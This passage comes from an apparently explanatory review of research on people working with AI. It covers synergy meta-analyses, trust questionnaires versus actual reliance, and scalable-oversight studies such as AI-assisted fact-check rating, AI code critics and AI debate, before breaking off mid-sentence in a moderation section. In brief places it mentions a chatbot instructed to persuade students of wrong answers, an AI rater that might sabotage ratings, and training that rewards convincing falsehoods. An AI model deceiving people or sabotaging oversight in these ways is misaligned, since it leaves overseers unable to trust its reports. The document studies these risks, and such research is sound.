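In October 2026, the same researchers tested this by pooling 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone (0.53) but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Removing eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to −0.20. The improvement up to 2023 had not continued, although the two analyses cover such different tasks and systems that comparing their exact figures means little.

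AI agents searched for the papers, selected which to include and extracted the numbers. To check this work, an agent built on a different company's model reviewed 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the original ones based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers made similar small checks themselves. They acknowledge that models from different companies may make the same mistakes.

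A more serious limit is that only 54 of the new analysis's 451 experiments scored the AI alone, and the estimate for synergy rests on those. In the other 397, assisted people may have done much better than people alone but still worse than the AI would have done alone. Small experiments also tended to report larger gains over people alone, as they had in the 2024 analysis. This can happen when small studies that find little or no gain go unpublished, so both estimates of augmentation may be too high.

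Two of the 2024 findings changed. Explanations were now associated with greater augmentation, and dividing the work was associated with both greater augmentation and greater synergy. *AutoAnalysis* treats these results as exploratory because it tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and because experiments that share one feature often share others. An explanation from a language model may also be a different kind of help, since a worked solution can give someone the substance of an answer, which highlighted words in a beer review cannot.

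*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled 21 results and found that people with generative AI produced somewhat more creative ideas than people without it (effect size 0.27, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.53). This is evidence of augmentation only, because the comparison doesn't show whether people with AI do better than AI alone.

A large experiment shows how little people may add when the AI is much more accurate than they are. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected questions on topics from graduate-level science to spotting deception. On 952 test questions, the majority answer of small groups of people was right 49.9% of the time, and the model GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time. A rule that chose between their answers by confidence was right 69.3% of the time. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9%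 of questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions these were. On the deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with reasons, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points on questions the model answered correctly and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. People tended to focus on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. The participants were all laypeople, and experts might have added more on the science questions.

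One recent study provides contrary evidence. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment by Riedl and Weidmann in which people working with an AI improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. The AI had no correct answer for them to copy on those questions, so they must have gained something else, perhaps a useful idea or a reminder of something they knew. But an AI is bound to score low on questions selected because it fails them, so the result shows that synergy is possible on hard questions but doesn't show that the pair would beat the AI on a whole test.

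### Time and feedback

People may fall short of a better AI because experiments give them little chance to learn when to rely on it. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) examined this in the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave such feedback in any condition.

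| Results included | Synergy with feedback (g) | Synergy without feedback (g) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| With explanations | 0.30 | −0.31 |

Across all the results, neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is weak. The difference is larger among results with explanations. Berger and colleagues argue that feedback helps people learn which explanations to believe. Someone who has seen the AI argue fluently for a wrong answer several times may begin to recognise the signs of such an argument.

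This account is plausible, but Bansal and colleagues' experiment is evidence against it. Their participants received feedback after every question, yet adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence still did not improve their decisions. The experiment found synergy in all 11 of its conditions with explanations, so it may account for many of the 24 results behind the 0.30. If so, the figure may be due more to the choice of an AI about as accurate as its users than to explanations. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis, adding each of the original study's other factors in turn, including whether the people or the AI performed better alone, and the direction of the results did not change. But only ten studies gave feedback, too few for such adjustments to separate the causes well, and none of the 74 studies compared people with and without feedback.

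There is more direct evidence that people improve with practice. Among participants who saw Cabrera and colleagues' warnings, accuracy on hotel reviews rose by about 0.6 points with each review, or about 18 points over the 30 reviews, so an average over the whole session understates their accuracy by the end. Berger and colleagues also had case-by-case data from three experiments, in which people learned to follow a better AI only when they had useful signals about its reliability.

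Researchers testing the proposal would need to assign feedback at random, score the AI alone and compare early cases with late ones. Even if feedback worked in such an experiment, many jobs provide little of it. Berger and colleagues note that people learn poorly when feedback is late or unreliable. A moderator may learn that a removal was wrong only when the user appeals, perhaps days later. If the AI misses a threat and the moderator leaves it up, the moderator may never hear about it.

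## Questionnaires about trust, compared with behaviour

A company that rarely learns whether its moderators decided correctly can still use a questionnaire to ask them whether they trust the AI. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires. But people's answers often don't match how they treat the AI's advice.

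### Trust scales

The most widely used questionnaire is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate each item from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven items express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers usually calculate the score by reversing the distrust ratings and averaging all 12.

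*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), an early report on the scale, describes how the researchers built it. They collected words from dictionaries, earlier questionnaires and students' descriptions of trust, and 120 people then rated how closely 96 of the words related to trust or to distrust. The two sets of ratings were almost exact opposites (r = −0.95 for automated systems), so the researchers treated trust and distrust as two ends of one scale. They then grouped related words and wrote a statement for each group. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires about human-robot interaction, object that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements themselves. A person can also feel some confidence in a system and some wariness of it, even if the two words have opposite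 meanings.

Scharowski and colleagues tested the statements on 1,485 people, who each watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One system worked well and the other failed: the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot said that the sky is brown. A model with separate trust and distrust scores fitted the ratings better than a model with one score, although one measure of fit missed the usual standard (0.103, where the target was below 0.06). The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, well short of the −1 that exact opposites would have. A single average can therefore be misleading. For example, a moderator who gives 2 to every item, trusting and distrustful alike, averages 3.7 after the distrustful items are reversed, and one who gives 6 to every item averages 4.3.

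People answered related items consistently within both the trust score (reliability of 0.94) and the distrust score (0.88). Consistent answers can still be biased, and *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the original scale is skewed towards positive ratings.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested whether trust scores change with how well an AI performs. They gave 270 people a short story about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app. People who read that the AI had performed well scored 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher on the Jian scale than people who read that it had performed badly. A statistical model that included the trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in people's stated intentions to use the AI. This is limited evidence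 that the scores predict behaviour, because "I can trust the system" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" are very similar statements, and participants never had to act on a recommendation.

Researchers usually give the full scale after a task, because answering 12 items during it would interrupt the work. McGrath and colleagues developed a three-item version for repeated use during a task. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) describes a scale with only two questions, whether people trust the system and whether they are prepared to rely on it. Many researchers write a single question of their own, which is quick but makes studies hard to compare.

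Other questionnaires measure a person's general propensity to trust automation, with items such as "My tendency to trust machines is high". Researchers can give these before people have seen the AI. In McGrath and colleagues' study, people with a higher propensity to trust machines also reported more trust in an AI that had performed well, but propensity to trust other people made no significant difference. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that earlier studies found propensity to trust did not predict reliance. It instead proposes asking about trust after each decision to see whether the answer predicts the next decision.

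Some newer scales cover more than the system itself. Körber's 19-item scale, reproduced in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), includes statements about the developers ("The developers are trustworthy") and about automation in general ("One should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems"). A moderator could think well of the AI and badly of the company that made it, so researchers need to score these topics separately. The eight-item Situational Trust Scale measures trust in an AI in a particular situation. In Scharowski and colleagues' data, it correlated at 0.85 with the Jian trust items, so the two scales rank people in much the same order.

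### Why trust and reliance come apart

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in automation and how much they depended on it. The average correlation across people was quite low, so those who reported more trust did not necessarily depend on the automation more.

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) describes a study in which seventeen military aviators did several simulated flight tasks at once and could hand some of them to automation. They filled in a questionnaire about their propensity to trust technology and, after each of four trials, the Jian scale, which measured their trust in this system. Aviators with a higher propensity to trust technology also reported more trust in the system, but neither measure predicted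 how they used it, though seventeen people are too few to rule out a moderate link. Aviators were more likely to follow a prompt to switch on the automation when their workload was higher. A busy pilot may hand over a task simply because there is no time to do it by hand.

The time it takes to check can have a similar effect. Suppose a moderator needs one minute to check a label, and checking would catch 60% of the AI's errors. If the AI is right on 85% of posts, checking 100 labels takes 100 minutes and catches nine errors, or about 11 minutes per error. Whether a moderator spends that time may depend on the quota as much as on trust in the AI. Moderators may also accept labels they doubt if they have to justify every override in writing, or check labels they trust if their managers blame them for wrong takedowns.

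Self-confidence can change reliance without changing reported trust. In the logical reasoning experiment in *Knowing About Knowing*, a tutorial showed participants their mistakes and explained the right answers. It made their estimates of their own ability more accurate but did not change their reported trust in the AI. Participants who had underestimated themselves then relied on the AI less appropriately than before. *Knowing About Knowing* suggests that learning how well they had done made these participants feel superior to the AI.

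People may also use an AI they distrust because the alternative is unpleasant. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) interviewed students who trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more. The students complained about AI's invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but social barriers discouraged them from asking an expert. The interviews help explain why trust and reliance can differ, but they can't show how common this is.

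*Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, reports a stronger link, with a correlation of 0.43 between trust in the AI and following its advice. Yet the correlations it lists for three groups, which saw different explanations or none, are all negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The overall correlation could still be positive if the groups that trusted the AI more also followed it more, but the groups would have to differ a great deal. Because of this conflict, the 0.43 is weak evidence that people who trust an AI rely on it more.

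### Calibrated trust

A high trust score isn't necessarily good, since people should not trust a system that is often wrong. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. To test calibration, researchers vary the AI's accuracy and see whether trust and reliance change too. Patton and Wickens found that when researchers made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. A survey could therefore exaggerate how much people have changed their behaviour.

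Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured both reported trust and behaviour. Students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's first answer. The 123 students in one experiment learned the right answer after each conversation, but the 128 in another did not. Students in both experiments rated the chatbot at the end.

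| | Right in all four | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With feedback** | | | |
| Adopted the chatbot's fifth answer | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Rating of its reliability (1–7) | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Rating of how often it was wrong (1–7) | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| **Without feedback** | | | |
| Adopted the chatbot's fifth answer | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Rating of its reliability (1–7) | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
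| Rating of how often it was wrong (1–7) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With feedback, trust and reliance both fell when the chatbot had been wrong, although 61% of students still adopted the next answer from a chatbot that had misled them four times in a row. Without feedback, students noticed that the less accurate chatbots were wrong more often, but they adopted those chatbots' fifth answers just as readily. A researcher with only the error ratings might have concluded that these students had adjusted their reliance to the chatbot's accuracy.

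Students felt unsure about the fifth question, which made them easy to persuade. A third experiment assigned feedback at random and used a final question that students had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. With feedback, 67% of students gave up their correct answer if the chatbot had always been right before, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the pattern also holds for confident answers. The percentages may not apply to ordinary assistants, because this chatbot had instructions to persuade people as effectively as it could.

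Such experiments can show whether trust moves in the right direction, but not whether it reaches the right level, because nobody can say which trust rating from 1 to 7 is correct for an AI that is right 85% of the time.

### Confidence ratings

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for a probability. If a moderator says the AI's labels have an 85% chance of being right, the company can compare that number directly with the AI's accuracy. Moderators can also state their confidence in their own answers. Confidence is self-reported, like a trust rating, but it concerns a particular case and often predicts what people do next better than a trust rating does.

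Jones and colleagues also found that people adopted the AI's answer less often when they were more confident in their own, and that this effect was larger when their own answer was right. Using a statistical model, they estimated that among people whose first answer was right, 82% of those who were 50% confident would switch to the AI's answer, compared with 60% of those who were 90% confident. Among people whose first answer was wrong, the estimates were 83% and 77%.

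Confidence is useful in deciding whether to follow an AI only if it separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibrated confidence doesn't guarantee this. A moderator who is right on 80% of posts and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but the number gives no clue about which answers are wrong. To measure separation, researchers can take every pair of one right and one wrong answer and calculate:

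separation = share of pairs with more confidence in the right answer + ½ × share of pairs with equal confidence

A score of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that confidence is always higher for right answers. On the 250 posts where the moderator and the AI disagree, the moderator is right on 100 and wrong on 150. Suppose the moderator feels sure about 70 of the right answers and 45 of the wrong ones. If each right answer is paired with each wrong one, confidence is higher for the right answer in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of pairs and equal in 0.42. Ties count as half, so the score is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. If the moderator kept every sure answer and switched to the AI's answer whenever unsure, 70 + 105 = 175 of the 250 final answers would be right. The total would be 875 of the 1,000 posts, up from 830 and above the AI's 850.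 Even moderately informative confidence could therefore produce synergy if the moderator acted on it consistently.

### Delegation and trust in a quiz tournament

Most of these experiments give people one AI and ask whether they accept its advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) also recorded whether people let an AI act without seeing its answer first. In its quiz tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose teammates from 16 AI agents. On some questions, any player or AI could buzz in and answer immediately, and a wrong answer shut out the whole team. Teams could mute an AI to stop it from buzzing. Other questions followed the two-step design, and teams saw an answer from each of their two AIs, along with a confidence score and an explanation.

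The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting AIs than they would have without muting. But 73% of muting decisions came later than would have been best with perfect foresight. One team muted an AI after it buzzed in and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence to a question whose answer was Christ.

On the two-step questions, the players' accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. An AI picked at random from the two was right 59.4% of the time, and always picking the better AI answer would have given 77.6% accuracy. This is clear synergy, but the question writers had looked for questions on which people and AI have different weaknesses.

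Confidence helped explain the remaining errors. Teams that were confident in a wrong first answer failed to adopt a right AI answer 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for unsure teams. In the paper's counts, teams were confident in 632 of 666 right first answers and 178 of 998 wrong ones, which gives a rough separation score of 0.89. This is probably too high, because the unsure group appears to include teams with no answer. Agreement from an AI could also mislead teams. In 31 cases, one AI repeated the team's wrong answer while the other gave the right one, and the team kept its wrong answer in 20.

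Gor and colleagues infer trust largely from such choices, along with the reasons players gave aloud. A muted AI still offered suggestions on the other questions, so a team could refuse to let it answer alone and still adopt its answers after reading them. A single trust rating would miss this distinction. But choices aren't a reliable measure of attitudes either. A strong team may mute an AI it trusts because the players would rather answer themselves.

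### What to ask people

Questionnaires are a good way to find out whether people are willing to use an AI and whether they think it helps. A company whose moderators are free to ignore the labels needs to know this, since an AI cannot improve decisions if nobody uses it. Open questions can also reveal why people accept or reject advice, although people may be mistaken about the AI's behaviour. For example, Jones and colleagues instructed a chatbot to argue for wrong answers every time, and students in the study rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7).

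A questionnaire cannot show whether decisions improved. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, found that people's ratings of trust and preference for AI explanations did not predict how well they performed on the same decisions when using those explanations. Physicians have also rated an AI as reliable while it was misleading them. A company that wants to know which of two versions of its moderation AI helps moderators more has to score their decisions, because ratings only show which version they would prefer to work with.

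## Experiments on checking AI-written statements

AI developers also depend on people's decisions, because they pay people to rate what their systems write. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people rate a chatbot's answers and a second model learns to predict those ratings. The developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. If raters miss a false statement because it sounds convincing, the training rewards convincing falsehoods. Developers also use ratings to test models and monitor them in use. Rating becomes harder as models take on harder work, so researchers have tried giving raters help from AI, an approach they call scalable or amplified oversight.

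Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, give several reasons for developers to keep people involved in rating rather than leave it all to an AI: people and AI make different mistakes, human values change, and a capable AI rater might one day sabotage the ratings. Their experiments at Google DeepMind examined the first reason by testing whether people can improve the ratings of an AI that is more accurate than they are.

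### Dividing cases by the AI's confidence

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict served as the ground truth. The AI rater, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of runs that agreed with this verdict.

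In the first wave of the study, 475 online participants rated the sentences without the AI's help, though they could search the web. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and individual participants 75.1%. A majority vote among the people who rated each sentence was more accurate than individuals but less accurate than the AI. The paper gives the vote's accuracy as 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another.

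The AI was much less accurate when its confidence was low. Jain and colleagues therefore kept its verdict only when its confidence was above 62%, and used the people's majority vote for the other 280 sentences. On those sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

The AI was right on about 1,682 of the 1,918 sentences, including 169 of the 280 it passed to people. That leaves 1,513 right out of the 1,638 it kept, or 92%. People were right on 200 of the 280, for a combined total of 1,713, or 89.3%. The combination shows synergy, even though nobody saw the AI's output before rating. The gain is only about 30 sentences. Even if people had rated all 280 correctly, the total would have reached only 93.5%, because the AI was confident but wrong on 125 of the sentences it kept.

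Dividing cases this way works only if the cases with low confidence are ones where people do better than the AI. They weren't in Xu and colleagues' experiment, and a similar rule barely beat the model alone. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they scored it, which probably inflates the result. Other thresholds also beat the AI alone, and 62% worked again with new ratings in a later wave, so the gain doesn't depend on a lucky choice of threshold. But the later wave used the same sentences and the same AI, so the rule still needs to be tested on new ones.

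### Nine forms of assistance

The second wave tested whether the AI could help people with sentences that were difficult for the AI. People were already more accurate than the AI on these, so its help could easily have made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues assigned about 720 people to ten groups. One group worked without AI, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and the last saw two full AI write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

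The table gives the accuracy of individual ratings on the 280 sentences for the unaided group and four of the assisted groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
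| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing write-ups | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. The paper also gives the unaided group's accuracy as 69.3% in one caption, but only 67.3% is consistent with the split between right and wrong verdicts. Evidence therefore appears to have raised accuracy by six points, not four.

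The AI's verdict was right on 169 of these sentences and wrong on 111. Seeing verdicts with reasoning gave raters about 25 more right answers on the 169 but about 18 fewer on the 111. Seeing evidence without a verdict gave them about 14 more on the 169 and 3 more on the 111. With evidence alone, the AI searches but leaves the judgement to the rater. The AI copies its quotations word for word from web pages, so they may be useful even when it draws the wrong conclusion from them.

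Raters who saw only evidence also had no verdict to follow. Their result on the 111 sentences therefore shows only that the evidence did not mislead them, not that they could resist bad advice. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted sentences by the AI's final verdict and did not check whether each piece of evidence was sound.

The harm from wrong verdicts with reasoning is well supported (p < 0.001). The overall benefit of evidence is less certain. Evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy, but its p-value of 0.023 is not corrected for testing nine forms, and it was not significantly better than most of the others. In a repeat of the comparison that paid raters a bonus for accuracy, evidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.4%, which was not significant. Raters also still followed wrong verdicts despite the bonus. All nine forms made raters slower, so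 some of the benefit of evidence may have come from spending longer on each sentence.

### The 91.3% result

The second wave had too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so the researchers ran a follow-up in which 264 people saw the search results and quoted evidence. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Using those votes for the 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave an accuracy of 91.3%, the paper's headline result.

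Jain and colleagues compare it with the 89.3% from the first wave and find a statistically significant difference (p = 0.001). But the two groups worked at different times, and the follow-up was open to everyone who had taken part before, so the extra two points may come partly from practice.

The comparison was fairer in the last wave because groups with and without help took part at the same time. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. The table shows the whole system's accuracy on the 1,918 sentences when different groups rated the 280. The AI alone scored 87.7%.

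| Who rated the 280 sentences | One person per sentence | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| First wave, unaided | Not reported | 89.3% |
| Second wave, unaided | 88.7% | Too few ratings |
| Second wave, with evidence | 89.6% | Too few ratings |
| Follow-up, with evidence | 89.8% | 91.3% |
| Last wave, unaided | 89.7% | 90.3% |
| Last wave, with evidence | 89.9% | 90.5% |

The first three percentages in the middle column are calculations from each group's accuracy on the 280 sentences. They make it possible to compare the sources of the gain:

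- **Dividing the cases** added about 1.0 point with one unpractised, unaided rater per sentence (87.7% to 88.7%).
- **Evidence** added 0.9 points in the second wave but only 0.2 in the last.
- **Practice** added about 1.0 point for unaided raters between the second wave and the last.
- **Majority voting** added 0.6 points in the last wave and 1.5 in the follow-up.

These gains overlap, so they cannot be added. Practised raters without help did about as well as less practised raters with evidence, which suggests that evidence mostly made up for inexperience. Part of the gain from practice may also come from a change in who took part, since better raters may have been more likely to return.

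Individuals with evidence were about equally accurate in the follow-up and the last wave, but the majority vote was 91.3% accurate in the follow-up and 90.5% in the last wave. The follow-up may have done better because it had more votes per sentence, or by chance. The best estimate is therefore that, among practised raters, evidence adds 0.2 points to the whole system's accuracy, or about four sentences in 1,918.

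In the last wave, the fullest assistance, which included reasoning, verdicts and the AI's confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. With a majority vote, the whole system scored 88.9%. A developer who tested assistance only on new raters could therefore keep using it after it had stopped helping.

### AI critics for code

An earlier form of help for raters was an AI critic, a model that points out errors in another model's answer. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained one at OpenAI to review code written by ChatGPT. To obtain code with known errors, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one. Other contractors then reviewed the code, either without the critic's comments or with the comments already filled in, which they could keep, edit or delete.

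The critic alone caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, even though the contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. But it invented problems and complained about trivial ones more often than the contractors did. On a second set of code, with bugs that earlier raters had found, contractors with the critic's help wrote more complete reviews than contractors alone. The assisted reviews were no more complete than the critic's, but contained fewer invented or trivial problems.

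Whether this counts as synergy depends on how the developer weighs missed bugs against false alarms. McAleese and colleagues could make the critic find more bugs by having it write longer reviews, but the longer reviews also contained more false alarms. Contractors using the critic achieved a better balance between the two than the critic alone did at any length tested. But if only missed bugs mattered, the contractors would have added nothing to the critic.

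The critic also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked as flawless, mostly in tasks other than coding. When it reported a problem in one of these answers, a second person who saw its review agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without the critic, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of answers marked flawless. Some of the difference may come from the critic persuading people, since these answers had no independent ground truth. The study also did not test whether better reviews lead to better models. McAleese and colleagues assume they do, but note that a critic could introduce consistent biases into the ratings.

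### Debates between AIs

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person judges which is right. A judge who could not find the flaw in a false argument may still recognise it when the other side points it out. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, which may be right or wrong.

Many of the early experiments used questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. The debaters were people or AIs in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested more persuasive AI debaters. Two later studies recorded what judges believed before the arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models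 Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life".

| Experiment | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people arguing | 84% | 74% |
| The same study, AIs arguing | 78% | 80% |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | 88% | 78% |
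| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges with mainstream beliefs | 71.1% (64.2% before) | 55.9% (63.4% before) |
| Carro and colleagues | 57.6% (41.3% before) | 48.8% (51.3% before) |

Debate did better in four of the five comparisons. The exception may be due to the weakness of the 2023 AIs, which quoted the story less than half as often as human debaters did. They were also poor at arguing for wrong answers, which made consultancy less misleading.

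Beating consultancy is a low standard, though, because a consultant assigned an answer at random argues for the wrong one about half the time, much more often than a useful AI adviser would be wrong. Developers also need to know whether judges do better after a debate than without any help. Carro and colleagues reviewed earlier work and report that debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly when the debaters and judge had the same information. In Jain and colleagues' study, where raters could search the web themselves, the two opposing write-ups produced the lowest accuracy of the nine forms of help. The study tested a weak version of debate, because the model had no training in arguing for both sides and raters had twice as much text to read as with any other form.

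In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges in the debate group improved on their own first answers by 16 points (p = 0.028). This gain is hard to interpret because the group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group and below the 50% expected from guessing. Their final accuracy was also low. Five AI models, all weaker than the one that wrote the debates, scored 85% to 93% on the same questions before reading any debate. The judges therefore achieved augmentation but remained far from synergy.

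Combining several judges also helped here. When the researchers grouped individual answers and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy after debate was 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the question with one another did not improve individual accuracy, which stayed at about 62%. Judges' confidence helped predict their accuracy. Those who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements met that standard.

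### Evidence and explanations in 2026

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) independently tests the difference between showing people evidence and showing them a verdict. Its 162 participants checked answers that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong by replacing correct ones with plausible errors. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI's explanation of whether the answer was right.

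| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw explanations caught only about two in five errors. This matches the DeepMind result for verdicts with reasoning, which also helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. The explanations made the test hard because the researchers had asked the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. The AI sometimes rejected a wrong answer anyway.

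Overall accuracy would be an even poorer guide if the AI made fewer mistakes. Suppose only 5% of answers were wrong, and each group caught errors and rejected right answers at the same rates as before. The group with explanations would then score about 95% and the group with paragraphs about 84%, although the second group would still catch twice as many errors. A developer who employs people to find errors should therefore report how many errors they catch and how often they reject right answers.

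*Show me the evidence* tested the effect of adding an explanation to an AI's verdict on a factual claim. Its 208 participants could open the source documents behind the verdict, and 64% of them opened both documents for every claim. Overall, participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, and adding an explanation made no significant difference to either rate. This result does not necessarily contradict the findings above, because every group saw the verdict and the AI's certainty, and the experiment did not test whether people would have done better with the documents alone.

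Raters increasingly have to check the work of AI agents, which may take dozens of steps to complete a task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people supervising an agent that uses a web browser. When people used the standard display of the agent's steps, they and the agent got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, the new display helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, though the test was too small to rule out a modest gain. Those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

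*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also found that confidence was misleading. Thirty-six people worked with a coding agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed a check, and sometimes code with a defect that the checks did not detect. They readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, because they ran only general checks or misread signs of the problem, and they felt highly confident while doing so. If only the code they felt unsure about had gone to a second reviewer, many of these defects would have been missed.

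## Studies of content moderation

On a social network, too, people check only a small part of what users write. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) describe how a post usually reaches a moderator. Software scans posts for policy violations and immediately removes those it flags with high confidence. Trained moderators judge less certain cases, posts reported by users, and appeals against removals. Reddit and Wikipedia depend on volunteers. Reddit's volunteers can write rules that delete or report every comment containing a certain word, and Wikipedia's editors undo one another's changes. AI can therefore help users who report posts, select the posts that moderators see, or advise moderators as they judge them.

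### Why moderation is hard to score

People who apply the same policy often disagree about the same post. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had three trained native speakers label each of 540,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. They measured agreement with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

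If moderators agree on 90% of posts and would agree on 80% by chance, kappa is 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 0.5. Kappa for the tweets was also 0.50, and ranged from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish. The researchers used the majority label, and the paper's first author then checked every tweet that anyone had called hateful. This check makes the labels more consistent, but also more dependent on one person's reading of the policy.

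Errors in the ground truth make a real improvement look smaller. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the moderator's, then for yes-or-no decisions

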